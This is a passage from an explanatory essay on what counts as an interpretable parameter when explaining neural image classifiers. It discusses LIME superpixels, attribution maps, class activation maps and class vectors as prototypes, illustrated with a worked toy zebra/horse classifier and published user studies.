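# What counts as an interpretable parameter in explaining neural image classifiers

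## What an image classifier computes and what an explanation of it must supply

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "horse", or "dense" or "fatty" for a scan of breast tissue. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Such a network can be very accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can say why it put a given picture in a given class. Interpretability research, often called explainable AI, is the attempt to explain these classifications.

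Someone might explain that a network classified a photograph as a zebra because of the area around the animal's flank, because the animal is striped, or because the photograph resembles one from the training set. These explanations use an area, a property and a stored picture, and researchers often argue about which of these is useful. Each can serve as an interpretable parameter, or unit for short, which is a variable that someone uses to state an explanation and whose meaning the intended audience knows. It is different from a learned weight, which is what machine-learning researchers normally mean by "parameter".

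### From pixels to a probability

The network receives a *pixel vector*, a list of brightness values. A colour photograph of an animal on grass, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, becomes 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and nothing in the list marks where the animal stops and the grass begins.

Most of the layers turn the pixel vector into *feature vectors*. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a layer computes from an image or from one patch of it. The last of these layers typically produces one feature vector for each cell of a coarse grid over the image. Earlier layers mix information between neighbouring pixels, so a patch's feature vector usually also depends on some of what surrounds the patch. The network then averages these vectors, coordinate by coordinate, into a single feature vector for the whole image.

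The last layer holds one list of weights per class, the *class vector*. To score a class, the layer multiplies each number in the average by the matching number in the class vector and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the *class score*, which engineers call a logit. A final step, softmax, converts the scores to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total. The classifier in *Experimental Comparison of Light-Weight and Deep CNN Models Across Diverse Datasets* (2026) works this way with an average 256 numbers long, except that it has two layers between the average and the scores rather than the single layer of the simplest design.

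Training also uses a *label vector* for each training picture, a list with a 1 for the class that people assigned to the picture and a 0 for every other class. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities for each picture come closer to that picture's label vector.

This example uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has two classes, zebra and horse, so a photograph that people have labelled "zebra" has the label vector (1, 0). The classifier cuts the photograph into four patches and computes three numbers for each patch. Its class vectors are (2, 1, 0) for zebra and (−1, 2, 1) for horse.

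| Patch | Feature vector | Zebra score | Horse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 8 | −4 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Average | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |

The average gives a zebra score of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 4 and a horse score of −1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. Softmax then gives zebra a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. This probability depends only on the gap of 3 between the scores, so scores of 104 and 101 would give the same result.

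The scores in the upper rows come from applying the class vectors to each patch separately, and their averages are exactly the scores of the whole image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) sets out this equality for any classifier that averages its feature vectors and then applies a single linear layer. One can treat such a classifier as a bag of patches, each contributing its own scores to the average. The equality holds only for scores. If each patch's scores are converted to probabilities first, the four zebra probabilities average about 0.56, well below the whole image's 0.95. The equality also generally fails when the average is followed by two layers with a nonlinear step between them, as in the 256-number classifier above.

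### A complete account that leaves a person no wiser

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes a nearly complete explanation of one output from a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The explanation lists every weight and connection in the network, the input numbers for the scan, and the rule that the scan is assigned to the most probable class. The grade can be deduced from this information. Philosophers of science call this a deductive-nomological explanation, which derives an event from laws together with particular facts. A radiologist who received it would have millions of numbers but no idea what in the scan had made the difference to the grade.

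Size is only part of the problem. The last step of the toy classifier fits on one line but is hardly more informative. The first coordinate contributes 3 of the 4 points in the zebra score and subtracts 1.5 from the horse score, so it decided the classification. But we can't tell from these numbers what the coordinate responds to, because every number in the table would be the same whether it rose with stripes, dry grass, or an agency's watermark on its safari photographs.

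Philosophers disagree about whether the full list counts as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues think it does, because a deduction is still a deduction when it becomes more complex, although complexity can destroy understanding. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". In his view, it is trivial if an explanation is whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true description that someone can always supply. He argues partly that nobody knows how to read the weights in terms of the original input, since the nonlinear steps make the effect of each input depend on all the others. That seems right, but it is a point about understanding, which Erasmus and colleagues already concede. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced the output,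 because many different settings predict equally well. This argument is much weaker, because anyone who has the file can read the weights it contains, even though training could have ended at others.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, withholds the name "explanation" for a different reason. No one can grasp the entire history of an output, including the training data, and he thinks an account that no one can grasp does not explain. In his view, an explanation must be both graspable and based on fact, and these requirements conflict because making an account easier to grasp usually distorts something. Part of the dispute is over what "explanation" means. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observe that what counts as interpretability depends on what one means by explanation and understanding. Still, no one in the dispute thinks the bare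 list gives an ordinary user what she asked for.

### Links, and a map between two spaces

The list does not connect its numbers to anything the reader already knows. The unit's *link* is the rule that makes this connection by tying the unit to pixel vectors or feature vectors. A link can be a mask that picks out certain pixels, a direction among feature vectors, a distance between two feature vectors, or a small predictor trained to output "striped" or "not striped". Without a link, the word "striped" is unrelated to what the network did.

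*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which links concepts to directions among feature vectors, defines an interpretation as a function g from one vector space, E_m, to another, E_h. It treats the state of a network as a point in E_m, whose basis vectors correspond to machine quantities such as input values and the numbers that the layers compute. People work in E_h, whose basis vectors correspond to concepts that humans can interpret. If g is linear, so that each concept's value is a weighted sum of machine quantities, the paper calls this linear interpretability.

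In the toy classifier, let E_m be the three-dimensional space of averaged feature vectors. Suppose there is good evidence that the first coordinate tracks stripes. Then g can keep that coordinate and drop the others, which sends (1.5, 1, 0.5) to "striped: 1.5". An explanation in terms of stripes now accounts for 3 of zebra's 4 points. It omits the second coordinate, which adds 1 to the zebra score and 2 to the horse score, and the third. Kim and colleagues expect such losses. They say that g need not be perfect, may fail to explain some of E_m, and cannot cover every human concept.

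E_h should not be taken very literally, because Kim and colleagues call its set of concepts unknown and nobody can directly measure a person's position in it. In practice they represent a concept with a set of example pictures, such as hairstyles and textures for "curly", and two people who chose different pictures could end up with different maps. The scheme is still useful because it separates two ways an explanation can fail. It can use a concept that the audience does not share, or it can attach a good concept to numbers that have nothing to do with it.

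### Who decides that a unit is interpretable

Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as something that people do to an explanation. People start with an explanation that is hard to understand and produce another that is easier. Suppose an explanation of the mammogram classifier mentions a variable v, and the reader does not know what v is. Someone investigates the set-up, finds that v stands for radiologically white tissue, and replaces v with those words throughout. Erasmus and colleagues call this a total interpretation because every part of the explanation has changed, including the statement to be explained. In a partial interpretation, that statement may stay the same while the reasons for it change. They add that one could then replace whiteness with tissue density, with some justification for the substitution.

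Replacing v with "radiologically white tissue" introduces an interpretable parameter. On this account, the reader decides whether the replacement has worked, since an engineer may understand a term that means nothing to a radiologist, but the reader does not decide whether the original explanation was correct. A unit is therefore interpretable *for* someone, and the evidence has to come from that person. The account gives little detail about what that evidence would look like. This matters because, as Räz warns, explanations become trivial if the person asking can decide freely whether an answer is adequate. For example, a reader may find "striped" clear when the network responded to grass.

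*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more testable proposal. It represents the user as a function h, which takes a description in human terms and returns the conclusion that this user would draw. A translation τ turns the network's quantities into human terms. We can then get a verdict in words either by translating the network's output or by translating its input and applying h. The network is interpretable for this user, under this translation, if both methods give the same verdict for every input.

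Their example is a function with two yes-or-no inputs, applied to pictures of zeros and ones. The first input translates to "is a one", the second to "is red" and the output to "is even". Given (0, 0), the function returns 1, which translates to "even". A user who is told that the digit is neither a one nor red also concludes that it is even, which matches the translated output.

We can apply the test to the toy classifier with a user who has only the unit "striped", linked to the first coordinate, and who reasons that anything striped to degree 1 or more is a zebra. She agrees with the network on the original picture but not on one whose average is (1.5, 5, 0.5). The stripe value is still 1.5, so she concludes "zebra", but the network scores zebra 8 and horse 9. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and for this user the network is only partly interpretable.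 A user with a unit for each coordinate could do better if she could also calculate the zebra score minus the horse score, which is three times the first coordinate minus the sum of the other two.

Under the paper's definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a translation and a user that fit it, so whether a function is interpretable in practice depends on which users actually exist. Checking every input is also impossible. Even pictures of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, come in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The paper therefore applies the check to a small set of concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but checking those is enough only if the concepts preserve everything in the picture that is relevant to the class.

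In one case, the translation pairs each Latin number word with an English word of the opposite meaning, and the two routes still agree. So a user can predict a network perfectly while giving its internal terms the opposite of their correct meanings, and would need further information to find the mistake.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep the test of whether a user can predict a model's outputs, but now call this ability "essential (but not enough)". They add that an interpretable model should retain only the information the task needs, that its variables should correspond to units people use, and that its calculations should have a form the user can follow. A student who can reason only with linear formulas will not follow a quadratic one, though a researcher may. Interpretability therefore still depends on the user, but the authors take her "mental models"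 as given, and experiments are needed to find out what they are. The authors also rule out, on principle, several methods that work on raw pixels, but a definition is weak support for that conclusion. If radiologists turned out to predict a network well from a map of important pixels, it would be odd to call the map uninterpretable.

Both accounts make interpretability relative to a person. Erasmus and colleagues require that the person understand better, but leave open how to measure this, while Barbiero and colleagues require that the person predict correctly. Páez would look more broadly at what the person can do with their understanding. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened if things had been different, and can perhaps repair or game it. This seems a better standard than prediction alone, since someone can learn to predict a network's outputs through long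 experience with it and still have no idea how to fix it.

### What carries the information and what the information is about

The word "feature" causes confusion because it can refer to something inside the network or something in the picture. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two influential papers on the internals of neural networks. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers contain features such as edge detectors, which are parts of the network, but they also wrote of dog-related features including heads, which are parts of the picture. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly meant properties of the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but elsewhere in the same paper they used the word for a direction in the network's activation space.

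Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory they depict is their content. A plainer word for vehicle is "carrier". In the toy classifier, the first coordinate is a carrier, and its content is stripes, if stripes are what it responds to. "Feature" can then be reserved for a pattern that some part of the network responds to, whether or not people have a name for it.

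*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the question of what contents a model learns to represent from the question of what in the model carries them, such as a single unit or a direction that cuts across several. Its example of the first question is whether a vision model can represent dogs or is only representing fluffy-looking things. The two questions need different evidence, because finding a carrier requires looking inside the network, while establishing what it represents requires varying the images. For example, a researcher who thinks a coordinate represents stripes can show the network striped shirts without grass, then grass without zebras. If the coordinate rises for the grass, the researcher has found a real carrier but given it the wrong name.

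A carrier can also hold information that does not affect a given score. Suppose that the third coordinate of the toy classifier tracks water. We could then use it to detect water in a picture, but water would not affect the zebra score, because zebra's weight for that coordinate is 0. Water would still add half a point to the horse score, which would lower the probability of zebra from about 0.97 to 0.95. Someone who knew only that the coordinate tracks water could not predict these effects.

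### Four questions for any unit

A unit can do well on one of the following questions and badly on another, so it is worth asking them separately.

1. What does it mean, and to whom? "Radiologically white tissue" is a fine unit for a radiologist and a poor one for most patients.
2. What rule links it to pixel vectors or feature vectors, and what is the evidence that the rule picks out the right thing?
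3. Can people use it, whether to predict what the network will do with a new picture or to notice that it has gone wrong?
4. Do they learn more from it than they could from the output? Suppose that someone explains the toy verdict by pointing out that zebra had the highest score. Everybody knows what a zebra is, the link is the class vector and is exact, and anyone who has the scores can predict the verdict every time. The person who wanted to know why it was a zebra has learned nothing.

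## Image regions: the superpixels of LIME

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, argue against building explanations from the variables already in the pixel vector, the pixels themselves. Such an explanation would give each pixel a weight for how far it raised or lowered the zebra score. People rarely understand pictures pixel by pixel, and rely on strokes and other larger patterns instead. Pixel explanations also tend to be noisy and hard to read as a whole, and they can change because of artefacts too faint to see or a constant added to every pixel. A single dark value might belong to a stripe, a shadow or a tyre, so a reader would learn very little from even a correct weight for it.

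Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer to compute a few meaningful quantities from the image and give weights to those. Their first suggestion is to group pixels with a mask. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already used such groups in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains a single prediction by any classifier and needs only the classifier's outputs. For images, LIME's units are *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels.

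### How LIME gives a region its weight

1. A segmentation program cuts the picture into superpixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the picture and hides a random selection of superpixels in each by painting over them.
3. The classifier gives each copy a probability for the class in question.
4. LIME fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which superpixels are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
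5. The user reads off the weight of each superpixel in the linear model, or just looks at a picture that highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) report in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME makes 1,000 copies of an image by default and tosses a fair coin for each superpixel in each copy. Their images had about 100 superpixels each.

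In symbols, let x be the picture, f the classifier's probability for the class, and g the linear model. Each altered copy z has a list z′, with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The squared difference is the linear model's error on one copy. The factor π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ controls how quickly. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K superpixels and infinite if it uses more. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in their image example. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so they first choose K superpixels with a standard selection method, the lasso, and then fit the weights by least squares.

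We can do this by hand for the toy classifier if each of its four patches is a superpixel and we explain the zebra score instead of the probability. Each patch contributes a quarter of its zebra score (8, 6, 2 or 0), so a linear model fits exactly. But the weights depend on what the network computes from a hidden patch, so we consider two cases. In the first, a hidden patch contributes nothing. In the second, the network encodes the grey paint as the feature vector (0, 1, 0), which has a zebra score of 1, so each hidden patch adds a quarter of a point.

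| Patch | Weight if a hidden patch contributes nothing | Weight if the grey fill is (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Score with every patch hidden | 0 | 1 |

Patch 4 was irrelevant and now counts as evidence against zebra, although the photograph and the classifier have not changed. Its negative weight means only that the classifier's zebra score is slightly higher when plain grey replaces the patch.

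Whether a patch counts for or against a class can also depend on which output LIME explains. LIME normally explains the probability, which here depends on the gap between the zebra and horse scores. Patch 3 adds half a point to the zebra score but a whole point to the horse score. If hidden patches contribute nothing, hiding patch 3 raises the probability of zebra from about 0.95 to 0.97. Patch 3 therefore counts for zebra when LIME explains the zebra score, but against it when LIME explains the probability.

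### What goes in place of a hidden region

A single grey fill lowers all four toy weights by the same amount, which preserves their order. LIME's default software fills each superpixel with its own mean colour, which can also change the order. Garreau and Mardaoui show mathematically that a region's weight can be close to zero when the fill resembles the region, even if the region is important to the classifier. This could easily happen with a zebra, because a segmentation program that follows colour might put a black stripe in its own superpixel, and filling that superpixel with its mean colour, black, would barely change it.

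Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, describe a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability. They cut it into 11 superpixels and hid all but one. Filling the hidden superpixels with black lowered the probability to 15%. Filling each with its own mean colour lowered it only to 78%, because the result was a blurry mosaic that the network could still classify. When they gave each superpixel a random colour of its own, the probability was 56%, apparently because the outlines of the regions still showed the dog's shape.

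They then repeated the comparison on many photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with between 5 and 40 superpixels in each. Mean colour consistently removed the least information, and it did worse as the superpixels became smaller and more uniform. On average, it made almost no difference which single colour they used instead. This is a good reason to avoid mean colour, but black or grey may still not be neutral for the particular picture being explained, because these results are averages over many pictures.

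A more recent proposal is to fill the gap with something realistic. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight rules for choosing a fill colour on a photograph of a band-aid, and none made the band-aid the most important superpixel. It came first when they used an inpainting network, a program that paints in plausible background. But the program can rebuild the hidden object from scraps at its edge. In one picture it restored three rose hips, and Lindl and colleagues had to widen the mask to remove them. Realistic fill also changes the question, because the weight now compares the region with likely background instead of a grey patch. Some comparison of this kind is unavoidable, since an image classifier can't accept a picture with pixels missing. The link between a superpixel and the network therefore includes the fill as well as the mask, and an explanation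 that leaves out the fill is incomplete.

### Where the cuts fall

The segmentation affects the weights even when the fill is harmless. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the weights LIME gives for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. If the shape is split among p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), so four superpixels get about an eighth each. The weights shrink because showing one piece makes no difference unless all the others are visible too. Evidence that the classifier needs as a whole can therefore look weak because the segmentation split it.

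Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found a practical case in a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Many scans in its training collection carry identification codes that reveal the type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on these codes. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents, once with ordinary superpixels and once with boxes drawn around each piece of text. With the text boxes, the code was the most important region in 15 documents. In 10 of those 15, LIME with superpixels ranked the code outside the top five, at about 39th on average, so someone checking the network this way would probably have missed its reliance on the codes. The comparison slightly favors text boxes because it starts from the documents on which they succeeded.

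They also ran LIME repeatedly on the same picture to see whether the random copies affected the ranking of regions. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.43 for quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, and 0.93 for the text boxes. They attribute the text boxes' stability to how well the boxes match the structure of the page. But a plain four-by-four grid, which ignores what is on the page, scored 0.975, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less stable. Having few regions seems to matter more for stability than having meaningful ones. Stability also does not guarantee a good fit. With text boxes, the linear model accounted for only about 56% of the variation in the classifier's outputs, compared with 22% for SLIC, another common superpixel method.

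### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the best-known test of LIME on people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

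| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Still, the jump from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations probably account for most of it. Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations for another reason, which is that the mean colour of a patch of snow is off-white, so LIME may have been replacing snow with something very similar. That would be a serious problem if the study used mean-colour fill, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe hidden superpixels as "grayed out". Ineffective hiding should also have given the snow a weight near zero, yet nearly all the students picked it out.

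LIME itself only highlighted some regions, and the students recognised the snow in them. A superpixel shows where the evidence is, but the reader has to infer what the classifier is responding to there. It may have been responding to snow, to brightness, or to a lack of grass, and the highlighted regions would have been much the same. The study couldn't separate these possibilities either, because its three evaluators accepted "snow", "background" or anything equivalent. Testing the classifier on a picture of a husky on white sand would help.

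Some features that a classifier uses have no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no set of visible and hidden regions could explain, because the sepia is everywhere. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which networks were trained to predict how authentic people would judge images to be. One family of networks did well mostly by tracking image quality. A map of important regions gives a reader no obvious way to tell whether a network is tracking quality or authenticity. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a version of LIME that lets users choose the regions by hand, similarly warns that location alone doesn't fully show whether a model has learned the right features. Better regions make it easier to understand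 which parts of an image matter, but the reader still has to guess which of their properties the model uses.

### Whether maps help people predict the classifier

The students in the wolf study had to say what they thought the classifier was doing. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set a harder test, in which people had to predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw an explanation with each picture they studied, but nobody saw explanations during the tests, because an explanation might give the answer away. Others saw a map of what stood out visually in the picture, made without reference to the classifier, in case any map would make people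 pay more attention.

The explanations were *attribution maps*, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered to the output. Colin and colleagues tested six methods of making these maps. They did not include LIME, and the most similar method they tested was Occlusion, which also covers parts of the picture and records the change in output.

In a new version of the wolf task, people without explanations correctly predicted 63% of the classifier's answers in the last round. The figure was 78% with Occlusion and 84% with Grad-CAM, which builds its map from feature vectors inside the network. The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The gains were smaller, with 86% in the last round for the best method and 79% without explanations. In the third task, a network had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the decisions shown were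 wrong. None of the six methods helped. In the last round, people without maps predicted 59% of the answers, and those with Grad-CAM predicted 54%. Maps of pixels or regions clearly don't work for every task, but they help with some, so it would be wrong to rule them out as explanations on principle, as Barbiero and colleagues do.

Faithfulness did not explain why the fox maps failed. Colin and colleagues measured it with a standard test, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they don't show *what* about a region mattered. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether their shape, width or colour counted, and both species have ears. In support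 of this explanation, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks that differ in many other ways.

The fox result agrees with earlier work on ImageNet, but newer publications add little evidence for or against it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same experiment with the same 1,150 participants. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a new study in which 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a map that doesn't help them predict anything.

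*Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) reports more direct evidence about the *what*, from an experiment in which 336 students learned to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. After each guess, one group saw the right answer alone, another saw it with a heatmap over the distinguishing features, and a third saw labelled arrows pointing to the same features. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand so that algorithm errors could not affect them. Students with heatmaps learned no faster than students with no explanation, while those with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer trials.

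These students were learning about birds, but an explanation of a classifier has to describe what the classifier uses, so its labels can't simply be copied from a bird guide. Pazzani and colleagues also trained two networks on the same photographs with different random starting weights. According to their heatmaps, each network used only one of the two markings by which birdwatchers recognise the species. A label for the other marking would therefore misdescribe the network, even though the bird has that marking.

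## Class-label vectors: explaining a decision with the classifier's own categories

An explanation can use the class names every classifier already has, instead of labels copied from a bird guide. Anyone who knows what a zebra is can understand the label "zebra", and nobody has to draw a mask or collect example pictures to get it. But the classifier's decision is also one of these names, so an explanation that uses them may only repeat the decision.

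### Three vectors that go by a class's name

A "class-label vector" used to explain a decision could mean any of three lists of numbers, shown below for the zebra photograph in the toy classifier.

| Vector | Toy example | What one number in it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Label vector | (1, 0) | Whether people put the picture in that class |
| Class scores | (4, 1) | How strongly the network favours that class |
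| Class vector for zebra | (2, 1, 0) | The weight of one coordinate of the feature vector |

The label vector is the easiest to read but the least useful for explaining a decision. It records how people classified a training picture, so a new photograph doesn't have one. Even when a label exists, the network doesn't receive it as an input when classifying the picture, so the label can't explain why the network gave its answer.

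The class scores come from the network, and a reader knows which class each score belongs to. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) therefore treats class labels as the concepts of a network's last layer and pixels as the concepts of its first. The size of a score is harder to interpret because only the gaps between scores matter. For example, a zebra score of 4 means little without the horse score.

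A class vector is less readable than it looks because only the whole vector has a familiar name, not its individual entries. If we know that (2, 1, 0) belongs to "zebra", we know which score it produces, but not what the feature multiplied by 2 represents. In ResNet34, a widely used network, each class vector has 512 such entries.

### One prototype per class

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, argue that an ordinary classifier has the structure of a "self-explainable" model. Such a model compares an image's feature vectors with stored vectors, called prototypes, and computes the class scores from the similarities in some simple way. They prove that a convolutional network, which computes feature vectors by sliding small filters across the image, is already a self-explainable model if it ends with an average and a single linear layer. Its prototypes are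 the class vectors.

The proof takes one line. Let h₁, …, h_R be the feature vectors of the R patches and c_j the class vector for class j. Then

((1/R) Σ h_r) · c_j = (1/R) Σ (h_r · c_j).

On the left side, the network averages the patches and then takes the dot product with the class vector. The right side describes a model that compares each patch with the class vector, using the dot product as the measure of similarity, and then averages the similarities. The two sides are equal for every picture because a dot product is a sum of products, and sums can be taken in any order. The proof leaves out the bias, a constant that many classifiers add to each class's score and that does not come from any patch.

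We can now read the toy classifier's patch scores as similarities. The zebra scores of 8, 6, 2 and 0 measure how similar each patch is to the zebra prototype (2, 1, 0), and they average 4. The horse scores of −4, 2, 4 and 2 measure similarity to the horse prototype (−1, 2, 1), and they average 1. The equality is the same one behind the bag of patches, but Boubekki and Clemmensen also interpret the class vector as something that the patches resemble.

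The dot product is an imperfect measure of resemblance, because it also grows with the length of the feature vector. The cosine is a better measure of direction, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Patch 2 has a cosine of 0.95 with the zebra vector and patch 1 only 0.89, yet patch 1 gets the higher score because its feature vector is longer. The zebra vector's dot product with itself is only 5, less than either patch's score, so by this measure both patches resemble the zebra prototype more than it resembles itself.

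Boubekki and Clemmensen partly fix this by dividing each patch's score by the squared length of the class vector, so that a prototype scores exactly 1 against itself. They say this makes the scores comparable across classes. But the network compares the undivided scores, which can rank the classes differently. If a picture scores 5 for zebra and 5.5 for horse, the network classifies it as a horse, even if the divided scores are 1 for zebra and 0.92 for horse.

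### Class activation maps

If we write each patch's score at its place in the picture, we get a map of where the class score came from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced these *class activation maps* in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and derived them by the same exchange of sums. If the toy patches form a two-by-two grid, the zebra map has 8 and 6 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The user enlarges the map to the size of the picture and lays it on top. Each class has its own map of the same picture. For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the round upper part and the "palace" map highlighted the flat lower part.

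To draw such maps, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of the popular networks of the time with an average and one linear layer. For GoogLeNet, this raised the classification error from 31.9% to 35.0%. They then tested whether the maps could find objects, by drawing a box around the largest connected area with values above 20% of the map's maximum. In ImageNet's localisation test, which allows five guesses per picture, the modified GoogLeNet had an error of 37.1% without any training on boxes. Networks trained with boxes had errors of 34.2% (AlexNet, an older network) and 26.7% (GoogLeNet).

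That was a remarkable result in 2015, but it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. A faithful map of the wolf classifier that relied on snow should highlight the snow, so it would fail a test of whether maps locate the wolf.

The equality is also exact only for the grid cells, not for the pixels underneath them. A patch's feature vector depends partly on its surroundings, so a high zebra score over a patch of grass may come from the flank next to it. Later variants such as Grad-CAM also work on networks that don't end in an average and a linear layer, but for those networks even the exact sum no longer holds. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image and still found positive scores there. They report that most methods in the family can make this mistake. Grad-CAM probably makes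 it because it gives each coordinate a single weight for the whole image, so a patch that the later layers discard still gets a score from weights that other patches determined.

### Why a class vector need not resemble its class

If class vectors are prototypes, we might expect pictures to lie close to their class's vector. Boubekki and Clemmensen tested this by measuring the average cosine between each class vector and the averaged feature vectors of pictures. They used a ResNet34 trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in ten classes (STL10) and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200).

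| Pictures | Cosine with the class's own pictures | Cosine with all other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| STL10 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| CUB-200 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which indicates weak similarity. The network still classified 99.4% of new digits correctly, so the vectors clearly work for classification.

A class vector is trained to give pictures of its own class a higher score than the other class vectors do, not to point toward those pictures. Suppose a network computes just two numbers, for stripes and grass, and zebra pictures average (1, 5) while horse pictures average (0, 5). The vector (1, 0) tells them apart perfectly, although its cosine with the zebra average is only 0.20. The vector (1, 5) matches the zebra average exactly, but it gives zebras a score of 26 and horses 25, which hardly separates them. A good class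 vector gives grass no weight because both animals stand in it. It can also contain negative weights, such as −1 for stripes in the horse vector, even though no horse has a negative number of stripes. In geometric terms, Boubekki and Clemmensen say that a class vector marks the half-space, or side of a flat boundary, where its class mostly lies, not the direction along which the pictures spread.

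The network's probabilities don't determine where a class vector points. If we add the same vector to every class vector, all of a picture's scores change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Adding (0, 0, 10) to both toy class vectors produces these scores.

| Patch | Zebra score | Horse score | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
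| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The new classifier gives every picture the same probabilities as the old one. But patch 4, which used to contribute nothing to the zebra score, is now its largest source, and the cosine between the zebra vector and the picture has fallen from 0.96 to 0.47. Only the last column is unchanged. Nothing in training favours adding such a large shared vector, so this probably isn't why the measured cosines are low. Still, a map for a single class depends partly on the shared vector, which doesn't affect the network's behaviour, and mapping the difference between two classes removes that dependence.

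A single vector per class is also a crude summary of pictures that may show a whole herd or one animal's face. When Boubekki and Clemmensen gave each class several vectors, one direction came to dominate each class. They then used the centres of clusters of training pictures as prototypes instead, which raised the cosines with the class's own pictures to about 0.8 or higher and barely changed accuracy.

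### Reading a transformer in class terms

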